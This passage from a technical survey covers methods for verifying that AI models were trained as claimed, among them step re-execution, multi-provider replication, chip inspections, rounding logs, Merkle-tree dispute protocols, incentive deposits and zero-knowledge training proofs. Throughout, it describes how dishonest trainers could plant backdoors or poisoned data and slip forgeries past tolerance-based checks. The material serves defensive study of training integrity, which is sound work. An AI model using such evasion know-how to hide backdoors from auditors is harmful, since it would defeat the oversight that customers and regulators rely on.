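In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) proposed Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor checks a language model during training. After each step, the trainer submits the new weights and the batch they claim to have used. The auditor starts from the previous weights and repeats the step, updating only the last layer or last few layers. If the result is too far from the trainer's weights, the auditor rejects the step.

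Freezing the earlier layers doesn't affect the comparison for a single step, because both sides calculate the gradient at the same starting weights. An honest trainer's last layer should therefore match the auditor's, apart from rounding. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay fixed, so the two calculations increasingly differ. Detection became less reliable when the auditor tried to check up to four steps at once.

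The experiments used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger, and another made it answer harmful ones. The refusal backdoor worked on 16% to 56% of requests with the trigger, depending on the model, when 10% of the batch was poisoned, and on 69% to 88% when 25% was poisoned. The backdoor for harmful requests generally needed much more poisoned data.

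Checking only the last layer revealed a difference at 10% poisoning in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, it revealed one only at 50%, but checking a few more layers improved detection. A batch held 16,384 tokens, so 10% was about 1,600 tokens. Choi and colleagues' smallest additions were thousands of times larger, because they compared checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

Seddik and colleagues report how much farther a dishonest trainer's weights were from the auditor's than an honest trainer's were, but they don't report detection rates. It therefore isn't clear how often a real auditor would miss an attack or accuse an innocent trainer. Their method also assumes that the trainer and the auditor have identical hardware.

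The auditor's step was up to three times as fast as the trainer's, so checking every step would take at least a third as long as the training itself. The auditor could check random steps instead, at the risk of missing the poisoned ones. The comparison only shows whether the trainer used the batch they declared. If they declare a poisoned batch, the auditor's result will match, and someone has to find the poison by reading the data.

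#### Giving the same work to several providers

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues designed a method for customers who can't run training themselves. The customer hires a main provider for the whole run and divides the run into stretches of k steps. The customer also sends some stretches, chosen at random, to other providers. Each provider working on a stretch starts from the same weights and returns its own result.

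The customer then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. The preferred measure, Zest, compares how the models respond when parts of an input are hidden, rather than only their weights. Honestly trained models should be about equally far from one another, while a backdoored model should stand out. The customer uses a statistical test to decide whether the main provider belongs to the honest group. This doesn't require exact agreement, so providers can use different random seeds.

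In the main experiment, eight providers were honest and eight each inserted a different backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues report that it also worked with as few as three providers and against attackers who knew the method and tried to imitate a clean model.

The 99.6% figure applies when the customer has chosen to repeat the stretch in which the provider cheated. If the provider tampers with a single step, the customer has an mk/T chance of choosing the stretch that contains it, where m is the number of repeated stretches, k the number of steps in each, and T the total number of steps. With n providers, the repeats add mk(n − 1) training steps.

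For a run with 45 stretches and three providers, repeating nine stretches at random adds 40% to the training cost and has a 20% chance of covering a single false stretch. Repeating all 45 is certain to cover it but adds 200%. Networks tend to forget a backdoor unless the attacker keeps reinforcing it, so a provider may have to tamper with several stretches, which gives the customer a better chance of catching it. If the provider had to tamper with five, nine random repeats would include at least one of them about 69% of the time.

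The method assumes that the providers don't collude and that enough of them are honest. It also requires the customer to give every provider the training data.

A regulator could instead test a company that sells model training by placing a trial order. *Mystery shopping* means sending an inspector who poses as a customer, and *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) applies it to these companies. A consumer protection authority defines a training task and prepares its own pool of clean and poisoned models. It then orders the same task from the company and uses the pool to classify the model it gets back as clean or poisoned. A clean result covers only that order, because the company could treat another customer differently.

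### Using the tests to regulate large models

For their tests, Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the training data, weights and code and will keep them secure. That is a lot to ask of a company whose data and methods are trade secrets, and governments that distrust each other would be unlikely to accept it.

Shavit would therefore run the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that only the results leave it. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for such a cluster, but they remain too slow for large training runs.

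The cluster must be able to reproduce part of the run. Shavit calculates that a run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would take 115,000 days on a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, at its full theoretical speed. If the developer saved enough checkpoints to divide such a run into 144 equal segments, re-running one segment would take a day on 800 of these chips. Choi and colleagues warn that the developer's hardware might be too specialised or expensive for the verifier to acquire. They suggest that the developer could re-run a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together, until what is left is small enough for the verifier to check.

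#### Data that doesn't exist before training

Developers now train leading language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. These answers become training data, but they don't exist when the run starts, so the developer can't include them in the hash that determines the seed. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training.

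When training data arrives in large portions, the developer can compute a new seed for each portion before training on it. This works if each portion is large enough that nobody can search through its possible orders for a convenient one. In reinforcement learning, however, the current weights help produce the next portion, so a developer who can influence the model's answers can influence the data after seeing the weights.

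The developer could commit to the problems, the scoring program and the random seeds in advance, and store the answers as the model writes them. The verifier could then re-execute the updates from the stored answers. But someone would also have to check that the model wrote those answers. Generating them again may not settle this, because a small rounding difference can change one word and then everything that follows.

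Proof-of-Training-Steps looks more suitable, since it uses only the previous checkpoint and the current batch. Seddik and colleagues consider it compatible with data that arrives during training, but they tested it only on ordinary fine-tuning and say that reinforcement learning, among other cases, still needs experiments.

One of Shavit's example rules limits models that have had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning for writing code. A regulator who could verify only the earlier training on existing text could not enforce that rule.

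#### Runs that nobody declares

All these tests start from a record the developer submits, so they can't catch a developer who trains a forbidden model in secret and submits honest records for every other model. Choi and colleagues compare their protocol to inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, because both let one side examine a system that the other has declared. Finding undeclared systems is more like monitoring uranium enrichment.

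Shavit proposed looking for secret training runs by inspecting chips. Each AI chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random times and log a hash of it. Governments would keep a register of who owns which chips, and inspectors would examine a random sample. For every hash they found, the developer would have to provide a training record that accounts for those weights. A secret run would leave hashes that the developer could not match to any declared record.

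The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips the secret run uses. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100 chips continues a run for 10²⁵ operations beyond the permitted limit and finishes within 30 days. The extra training takes 115,000 chip-days, so it needs at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip logs its weights once every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have done so by the end of the run. Each random inspection then has a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and 63 inspections in a month give a 90% chance of finding it at least once.

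For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching a smaller illegal run would require more inspections because the run would use fewer chips.

These estimates assume that every relevant chip keeps a log that its owner can't alter without leaving physical traces. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features, and governments may not know where they are. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model on a few chips, which this system isn't designed to detect. The same chips also run climate simulations and other scientific programs, and Shavit knows of no simple way for a chip to distinguish these from training. Some chips would have to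 be exempt from logging, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips the developer let them monitor.

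## Exact re-execution and dispute protocols

If a rerun reproduces the recorded weights bit for bit, the verifier can set the tolerance δ to zero. The two sides then compare 32-byte hashes instead of measuring the distance between two sets of weights. Forgeries that rely on δ fail because even the smallest false step between checkpoints changes the hash, as does a substitute batch that gives nearly the right update.

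Long sums can round differently on different chips if the chips add in different orders. To get identical bits, engineers can make every chip add in the same order, or let each chip add in its own order and remove the rounding differences afterwards.

### Using one order on every chip

*Verde* (2025) describes Gensyn's system for settling disputes over training. The system uses a library called RepOps, which makes every device perform operations in the same order. In the earlier example, every chip would add 1 to 100,000,000 before subtracting 100,000,000, so they would all get 0. This is less accurate than getting 1, but verification only requires that the results match.

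This method takes little storage, since the prover can publish one hash per step and save full checkpoints only occasionally. It slows training because it adds numbers in a fixed order, while ordinary routines split each sum in whatever way suits the chip. For OPEN-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, the fixed order took about five times the usual computation.

### Rounding away the differences

In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the prover computes each layer in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output to 32 bits before the next layer uses it. Differences between chips affect only the last few digits of the 64-bit results, so the prover and verifier usually round to the same 32-bit number.

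The exceptions are results that lie almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The table uses whole numbers instead of 32-bit ones to illustrate the problem.

| Prover computes | Verifier computes | Prover rounds to | Verifier rounds to | Prover's log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | 2 | 3 | Down |
| 2.9999 | 3.0001 | 3 | 3 | Ignore |

In the first row, the verifier reads "down" in the log and changes the 3 to a 2. In the second row, the prover and verifier already agree, although the prover rounded up and the verifier rounded down. If the verifier copied the prover's direction, it would get 4. The prover therefore logs a direction only when a result is more than a threshold τ away from the number it rounds to.

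The best threshold depends on the operation. For convolutions, which involve many long sums, it was 0.305 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. It was higher for normalisation layers, at 0.499, because their results vary less between chips.

The experiments used three Nvidia GPUs (an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti) in every combination of prover and verifier. The researchers trained ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly in every case. When the researchers used rounding without the log, the models still diverged. They also had to write their own version of dropout, because the standard random number routine gave different results for long inputs even with the same seed.

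With an unoptimised program that wrote the log to disk, training took the prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues also list slow higher-precision arithmetic as a limitation of the method.

#### The size of the log

The log has an entry for every number that each layer outputs, so its size depends on the batch size and the size of the layers' outputs. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the size of one checkpoint at 4 bytes per weight.

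| Storage per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log with one entry per byte | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log with five entries per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| The same log after compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| One full checkpoint | 92 MB | 468 MB |

Srivastava and colleagues put the storage for the original proof-of-learning scheme at 2.78 GB for GPT-2, more than 140 times what their log needs. That figure seems to include more than the 32-bit weights, which are only about 23 times the size of the log. The comparison also assumes a checkpoint at every step. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, GPT-2 would need an average of 4.7 MB per step, less than the log. For ResNet-50, the log takes more space than saving a checkpoint at every step, and it would reach about 7.5 TB over 100 epochs of training.

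The verifier uses almost none of the log. For ResNet-50, it made about 25 corrections per step, out of roughly 456 million entries. Coarser rounding reduced the number of corrections, and at 27 bits neither task needed any, though training took longer. The prover still has to store the whole log because nobody can yet predict which entries the verifier will need.

A dishonest prover could also choose rounding directions that produce a model it prefers. A step with 25 doubtful results gives it 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations to search. All these models come from the agreed data and settings and differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues therefore think that a prover couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work. The verifier should also reject any correction to a result that isn't close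 to the halfway point, because otherwise the prover could choose how every number is rounded.

#### How large a run can be reproduced

In these experiments, results from pairs of GPUs matched exactly for models of up to 117 million weights. OPEN-1B is about 14 times as large, but still far smaller than leading language models, whose developers spread each training step over thousands of chips. The chips' gradients then have to be combined in another long sum, which both runs must also compute in the same order. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work.

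### Finding the disputed step

Once honest reruns match exactly, two parties who disagree about a training run can find the step where their results first differ. A third party, the *referee*, then reruns only that step. Srivastava and colleagues adapted this procedure from a method for checking long computations on blockchains.

The trainer and the verifier must first agree on the starting weights, the data, its order and the settings. The verifier repeats the training, and both sides compute a hash of the weights after each step. They combine these hashes in a *Merkle tree*, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash called the root remains. If the two roots match, so do the weights after every step.

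If the roots differ, the search for a 78,000-step run goes as follows:

1. The parties compare the two hashes below the root, each of which covers half of the run.
2. They continue in the earliest half whose hashes differ, and split it again.
3. They repeat this until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints, with the first the same for both sides and the second different.
4. The referee takes the agreed checkpoint, reruns one step and sees whose hash matches the result.

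A run of 78,000 steps needs 17 halvings, because 16 can handle only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, steps. If each party sends two hashes per level, each sends about 1 KB in total. The referee also needs the disputed batch, any rounding log for that step, and the weights from the agreed checkpoint (1.08 MB for ResNet-20). The hashes should also cover the optimiser's running averages, because the referee can't compute the next step without them.

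The parties can store hashes of all 78,000 checkpoints, which take up 2.5 MB, and save the full weights only every few hundred steps. They can recompute a disputed checkpoint when they need it.

The referee rules against a verifier who makes a false accusation or a prover who cheated. A prover who refuses to reveal a requested hash in time also fails the audit.

The referee does very little work, but the verifier repeats the entire run. In the ResNet-20 example, top-Q checking requires 10,000 steps, while this method requires 78,000 plus one. The method makes sense when customers rarely ask for an audit, or when a smaller company wants to check a single suspicious model.

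The method suits outsourced training better than ownership disputes. A customer can fix the starting weights and data before the provider begins, but a thief can choose both, so a thief who falsely claims a lucky initialisation would still pass verification.

### If nobody honest repeats the training

A referee steps in only when two parties disagree, so a false result stands if the prover and everyone who repeats the training submit the same false hashes. The method therefore needs at least one honest party to do the full rerun. One is enough, however many others are dishonest, because the referee will confirm its result.

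Hiring more verifiers helps only if they are independent. Suppose each of three verifiers has a 10% chance of accepting a false result. The probability that all three accept it is 0.1% if their decisions are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they all rent machines from the same compromised data centre. *Verde* warns about collusion and shared faults of this kind, and calls for a large pool of unrelated trainers.

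Someone also has to pay these trainers for the rerun and for taking part in disputes. *Verde* leaves this open and suggests BoLD, an existing protocol for blockchain disputes, as a possible model. A referee on the Ethereum blockchain couldn't easily repeat even one step of training, because the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs the blockchain's programs, has no built-in support for floating-point numbers.

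### Making cheating unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* aims to ensure that a prover never earns more by cheating than by doing the work, which is a weaker goal than catching every forgery. The verifier reruns a few random stages after the prover has committed to its weights. The scheme assigns the prover a random seed and assumes that both sides get the same result, so it omits the usual tolerance for numerical differences. The paper notes in a footnote that different machines may round differently, and suggests using high precision with a very small tolerance.

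Let R be the prover's reward, F the deposit it loses if caught, S the computing cost it saves by cheating, and p the probability that the verifier catches it. If no other prover is competing for the reward, honesty pays better when

p × (R + F) > S

Suppose a training run has 1,000 stages and costs $1,000. The reward is $2,000, there is no deposit, and the verifier checks ten random stages. An honest prover makes a profit of $1,000. A prover who skips 100 stages saves $100 but passes the audit with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The average reward for cheating is therefore $697, so after spending $900 on the other stages, the prover loses $203 on average.

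Even a single check would make honesty the better choice. A cheating prover would still save $100 but would lose the $2,000 reward one time in ten, for an average loss of $200.

Competition makes cheating more attractive, because a prover who skips stages finishes sooner and is more likely to claim the reward first. The paper's general theorem accounts for this. Without a deposit, the number of checks it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of stages, but a fixed number is enough if the deposit is comparable to the reward.

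#### When the false model is worth more than the deposit

The calculation assumes that a prover cheats only to save computation. An attacker who plants a backdoor may save nothing and still profit from the finished model. Su and colleagues include this private gain, V, in their own condition, along with the probability e that an honest prover fails the audit:

(p − e) × (R + F) > S + (1 − p) × V

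Suppose the prover in the example needs to tamper with only one of the 1,000 stages, and the backdoor is worth $10,000 to it. Ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding the false stage. Even with a $2,000 deposit and no false alarms, the expected penalty is 1% of $4,000, or $40. The expected gain is 99% of $10,000, or $9,900, so cheating is still profitable.

To prevent this, the deposit would have to exceed $988,000. If it stayed at $2,000, the verifier would have to rerun at least 715 of the 1,000 stages. No deposit is large enough if false alarms are at least as likely as detection.

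*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* discusses such attackers in an appendix and proves a loose limit on how many stages they can falsify. In a run of 1,000 stages with 50 checks, it guarantees 99% detection only if the prover cheats in more than 184 stages. The paper also suggests using compressed copies of the weights to look for unusually large updates. An attacker who kept the false updates small could evade that test, as forgers evaded top-Q checking.

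#### Why verifiers may not bother to check

If incentives deter every rational prover from cheating, a verifier can save the cost of checking by approving every record. Once verifiers do that, provers can cheat safely again. This problem is called the *Verifier's Dilemma*. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* proves that if verifiers can report only "success" or "fail" and checking has any cost, no system of payments can make honesty the best choice for both provers and verifiers.

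To give verifiers something to find, the prover secretly picks a share of the stages, 20% in the paper's experiments, and trains each with one of two alternative seeds. These stages are valid training, but a verifier can identify the seed only by rerunning them. Verifiers earn a reward for each seed they identify and pay twice that amount for a wrong report. Five verifiers check the same stages, and at least three must agree.

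With 20% of stages marked this way, the paper sets the reward for each marked stage at more than 11 times the cost of rerunning a stage. A lazy verifier who reports every stage as normal then loses at least 4.4 times that cost per stage on average, while an honest verifier makes a profit.

The hidden stages also let a dishonest prover claim that a false stage used one of the alternative seeds. If the normal seed doesn't match, a verifier tries only one of the other two and, if that fails, assumes the prover used the untried one. The false stage therefore has a 50% chance of passing even when all five verifiers check it honestly.

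In tests with small image classifiers and a run of 1,000 epochs, each verifier checked 50 epochs in 6.1% of the training time. The five verifiers together do about 31% as much work as the prover, though the paper describes the overhead as low. At the reward above, they would collect more than 55% of the training cost. The tests ran on one computer with an RTX 4090, so they don't show whether honest results would match on different hardware.

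### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues keep a tolerance but apply it to gradients. In OVIG, their system for outsourced training, the customer fixes the starting model, data, batches and settings in advance, so a forger can't choose a near-zero learning rate. The provider commits to checkpoints s steps apart, where s is the *stride*, and a committee reruns randomly selected intervals between them.

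For each interval, a committee member now has two versions of the final weights, the provider's and its own. It computes the gradient of the loss at each version, using the same batch, and compares the two gradients weight by weight. The differences must stay below limits at 23 points in their distribution, such as the 50th and 90th percentiles. A single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights.

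The limits come from honest reruns on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. For the attack tests, Su and colleagues multiplied these limits by three as a safety margin.

#### Which forgeries OVIG caught

The researchers tested OVIG against four ways of cheating when training a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. The provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, secretly computed in 16-bit precision, or altered the data slightly. In each test, the provider cheated in 200 of 1,000 intervals. OVIG caught every false interval and rejected no honest ones. The errors in the false intervals were typically at least 700 times the limits.

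A harder test used an attacker who knew the limits. At each of 100 training steps, the attacker added a small push towards a wrong answer of its choice, as large as the check allowed. The targets were the 100 examples on which the model was closest to changing its answer. The attack changed 86% of the answers for the language model Qwen3-4B and 100% for the two classifiers when there was no check, but none when OVIG was used.

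The researchers repeated the attack against a check that measured the ℓ2 distance between weights:

| Model | Success against ℓ2 distance, stride 1 | Stride 100 | Stride 2,000 | Success against OVIG, every stride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 5% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The attack also succeeded 86% of the time against a version of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test and 64% of the time against a version of replicated execution, though each test covered a single check rather than the full protocol. Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal the attack either. In a separate experiment, the attacker changed all ten chosen answers while the model's overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

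The results cover only limited kinds of training. In the main Qwen3-4B tests, the provider trained only one part of the model, about 25 million of its 4 billion weights. OVIG can't detect a change that barely affects the gradients on the test batch. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser's running averages.

#### False alarms and cost

OVIG rejected at most 0.433% of honest training steps before the researchers tripled the limits. With the tripled limits, the worst rate was 1.1%, which occurred when they set the limits on one dataset and used them on another. This rate is per interval, and one rejected interval fails the whole audit. If the committee checks 25 intervals, an honest provider would fail about 24% of audits at that rate, so the limits need recalibrating when the data changes.

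For a run of a million steps, Su and colleagues recommend using a stride of 2,000 and checking 5% or 10% of the intervals. At that stride the provider stores about 46 GiB, compared with 91 TiB at stride 1. They report that verification by a five-member committee adds 14.3% to the computation at the 5% rate, excluding the initial calibration. Five members each rerunning 5% of the steps would repeat the equivalent of 25% of the training, so this figure is right only if rerunning a step takes little more than half as long as running it originally did.

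In the OVIG paper's own comparison, the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues required 4.75 times as much extra computation and about 1,150 times as much storage as OVIG. This setting favours OVIG because the logs must cover the whole model even when the provider trains only a small part of it.

The recommended deposit for the 5% audit is $493. The published deposits equal the committee's fee plus about $24 divided by the share of intervals checked, so they appear to account for the computation a cheater saves but not for any private gain. For a backdoor worth $10,000 hidden in one interval, the paper's own condition requires a deposit of about $211,000 minus the reward, assuming the paper's false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The system also relies on most of the committee being honest, whereas exact re-execution needs only one honest party.

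### Spot checks with a statistical screen

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues' system for scientific training runs, the verifier first compares the submitted gradient statistics with those of its own reference run. It then reruns ten random 50-step segments from committed checkpoints.

One of the statistics measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction:

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

Here ḡ is the average of the gradient's entries and σ is their standard deviation. If an attacker reverses the sign of a share s of the entries, the average shrinks to 1 − 2s times its original value, and η falls to about (1 − 2s)² times its value in an honest run. Reversing 10% of the entries leaves η at about 64% of that value, and reversing 30% leaves it at about 16%. The verifier rejects a run if η is below 40% of the reference value, so this test alone catches strong sign-flipping but usually misses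 a 10% reversal.

The researchers tried three kinds of forgery on three small networks. They reversed the signs of some gradient entries, corrupted some training examples, or skipped the last training steps and filled in the record with copied statistics. Each forgery affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, examples or steps.

| Type of run | Share that SciCheck accepted |
|---|---|
| Reversed signs or corrupted data, any amount | 0% |
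| Last 10% of training skipped | 31% to 47% |
| Last 30% skipped | 2% to 4% |
| Last 50% skipped | 0% |
| Honest, image classifier | 95.6% |
| Honest, the other two networks | 100% |

With ten checks, the verifier misses between about a third and a half of the provers who skip 10% of the steps. By the formula for random checks, it would need 29 checks to catch 95% of them. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that 29 checks would take about one to four seconds.

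Full verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. For a network with 300,000 weights, retraining took 24.8 seconds and verification took 51.6, including 0.38 for the ten spot checks. The spot checks alone did as well as the full system on two networks and slightly better on the third, where the statistical screen caused extra false alarms. A verifier who has the checkpoints could therefore drop most of that screen, but would still need some honest reruns to set the tolerance.

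That tolerance is sometimes very loose. It caps the reproduction error at a fraction of the distance the weights move in the verifier's rerun. For the image classifier, whose calculations weren't exactly repeatable, that fraction ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a segment passed although the prover had trained only the first 35 of its 50 steps. A forger could deliberately exploit such a loose tolerance, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test forgeries designed to pass re-execution.

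Their protocol also doesn't require the committed segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model. A prover could therefore commit to segments from an honest run and hand over a different model. The verifier can prevent this by comparing hashes to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the final segment ends in the submitted weights.

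## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Most of the checks described so far require someone to rerun part of the training, and usually to see the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* of training moves the work to the prover, who computes a file showing that every step is correct. The verifier can check this file without seeing the data or the weights. Because the proof covers every step and allows no error, forgeries that rely on a tolerance or on unchecked steps fail.

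The prover publishes commitments to the dataset and the starting weights. It then trains the model, writes each step as a set of equations, and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the commitments. The proof consists of answers to random challenges, and a prover who violated even one equation would have only a negligible chance of answering them all correctly. The verifier ends up with a commitment to the final weights and evidence that they follow from the committed inputs.

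### One training step as equations

Take a linear layer with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and one output, z. Its weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.25, the right answer is y = 2, the loss is ½(z − y)², and the learning rate η is 0.1.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the prover has to convert fractions to whole numbers. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and rounds the result. This is a *fixed-point* format, because every number has the same number of binary places.

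| Quantity | Equation | Value | Fixed-point value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output z | x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ | 1 | 65,536 |
| Error g | z − y | −1 | −65,536 |
| Gradients | gx₁ and gx₂ | −1 and −2 | −65,536 and −131,072 |
| New weights | w₁ − ηgx₁ and w₂ − ηgx₂ | 0.6 and 0.45 | 39,322 and 29,492 |

The learning rate becomes 6,554 instead of 6,553.6, so the new weights are really 0.600006 and 0.450012.

Multiplying two fixed-point numbers also multiplies their scaling factors. The sum for the output comes to 65,536², and the prover has to divide it by 65,536 to return to the original scale. It does this by supplying a quotient q and a remainder r such that

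sum = 65,536 × q + r

The prover must also show that r lies between 0 and 65,535. Otherwise, it could pick any q and choose r to make the equation true.

A real layer has thousands of inputs and outputs, and checking each multiplication separately would take too long. Many systems instead use the *sumcheck protocol*, described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The protocol reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds of challenge and answer, so a sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds.

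Networks also need a non-linear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Addition and multiplication alone can't express it. For each input Z, Sun and colleagues have the prover commit to the absolute value Z′ and a sign bit S, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The output A and the gradients on the two sides of the function, G_Z and G_A, must then satisfy three equations:

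Z = Z′(2S − 1), A = Z′S, G_Z = G_A S

If Z is −3, then Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so both A and G_Z are 0. The verifier picks a random number, multiplies the second equation by it and the third by its square, and adds all three equations. If any of the three is false, the combined equation still holds for at most two values of the random number.

### Combining the steps

Training repeats the same few operations in every layer and step. Sun and colleagues stack these operations and prove them together. Because the prover has already committed to the inputs and outputs of each ReLU, the proof doesn't have to follow the order in which training ran.

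The test network had eight hidden layers and about 10 million weights, and trained on 64 pictures per batch. Proving the operations one after another took 49 seconds per training step. Stacking the layers within a step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps cut it to 0.84 seconds. Larger stacks were no faster, because they no longer fitted in the GPU's memory, but they made the commitments smaller. The prover has to keep the weights from every step in a stack, which takes about 41 GB for 1,024 steps of this network.

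*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines the proofs for individual training steps by *recursion*. The proof for the second step establishes that the step is correct and that the first step's proof passes verification. The third proof does the same for the third step and the second proof, and so on. The verifier checks only the last proof, and neither its size nor the time needed to check it depends on how long the training ran.

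### How long proving takes

Both of these systems prove ordinary training of image classifiers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers language models, but only a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The last column of the table multiplies the proving time per step by 78,000, the number of steps in the original ResNet-20 run. The networks here are much larger than ResNet-20, so the column shows how long it would take to prove a run of that length on them, not how long it would take to prove the ResNet-20 run.

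| System | Prover time per step | Proof size | Verifier time | Prover time for 78,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 10 million weights | 0.86 seconds | 8.7 kB per step, with commitments | 0.19 seconds per step | 18.6 hours |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 10 million weights | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 seconds for the whole run | 2.2 years |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, LoRA | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | 4.1 MB for the whole run | 0.18 seconds for the whole run | 15 to 28 days |

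Sun and colleagues' prover is about a thousand times as fast as Kaizen's, but their verifier does much more work. Over 78,000 steps, the proofs and commitments would total about 680 MB and take about four hours to check. Kaizen was also tested with batches of only 16 pictures, and its network, VGG-11, has a more complicated structure than the one Sun and colleagues used.

In Xia and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the fastest time for fine-tuning language models is 16.8 seconds per step. VeriLoRA, also in the comparison, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the training step itself. At that rate, 78,000 steps would take 110 to 225 days.

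Generating these proofs is slow partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80 GB chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. They also found from their measurements that the slowest operation changes with the proof system and the length of the input, so a chip that speeds up one operation may not help much overall.

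#### Proving what the GPU really computed

The fixed-point format creates a problem that faster hardware wouldn't solve. Developers train in floating-point numbers, but existing systems prove a fixed-point version of the calculation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) consider this acceptable for a single answer from a model but not for training, where the aim is to prove what the GPUs did. Because of rounding, a developer who repeated a finished run in fixed-point numbers could end up with noticeably different weights. For the proof to cover the released model, the developer would have to train that model in fixed-point numbers from the beginning.

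The proposed design proves the floating-point calculation itself, but only for steps that an auditor picks at random. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the network. During training, the GPUs publish hashes of selected intermediate values, and devices called *taps*, attached to the network cables, separately hash the traffic between machines. When the auditor picks a step, the developer reruns it and proves that sampled parts of the calculation match the earlier hashes. The developer produces this proof with a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The taps are meant to stop a developer from inventing a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

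Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the training cost of a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. They cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead of older proof methods at about 500,000 times. At that rate, the same computers would need about 41,000 years to prove a 30-day run.

The two figures aren't directly comparable because the lower one covers only the extra work during training, not the proofs themselves. It also describes a system that nobody has built. Most of that extra work comes from making the GPUs produce identical results each time, which added 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100 chips training a model with 7 billion weights. This is far less than the fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B, whose results had to match on different types of chip. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres,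 or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years.

### Proving the result instead of the path

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) proves that the final weights are close to the best possible weights for the committed data, without following the training at all. This works for convex models, such as the one-weight example with the loss (W − 5)². The gradient is 2(W − 5), so its size is always twice the distance to the optimum. A prover who shows that the gradient's size is at most 0.001 has shown that the weight is within 0.0005 of 5.

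The work needed to produce the proof no longer grows with the number of training steps. However, the proof doesn't show who did the training, how much computation it took or which steps it went through, so a thief with the weights and the data could produce the same proof. The method doesn't work for deep networks, where the gradient can be close to zero at many different points.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives up the same claims for language models. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using texts of 512 tokens. These times cover only the network's main operations,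 so a complete proof would take longer.

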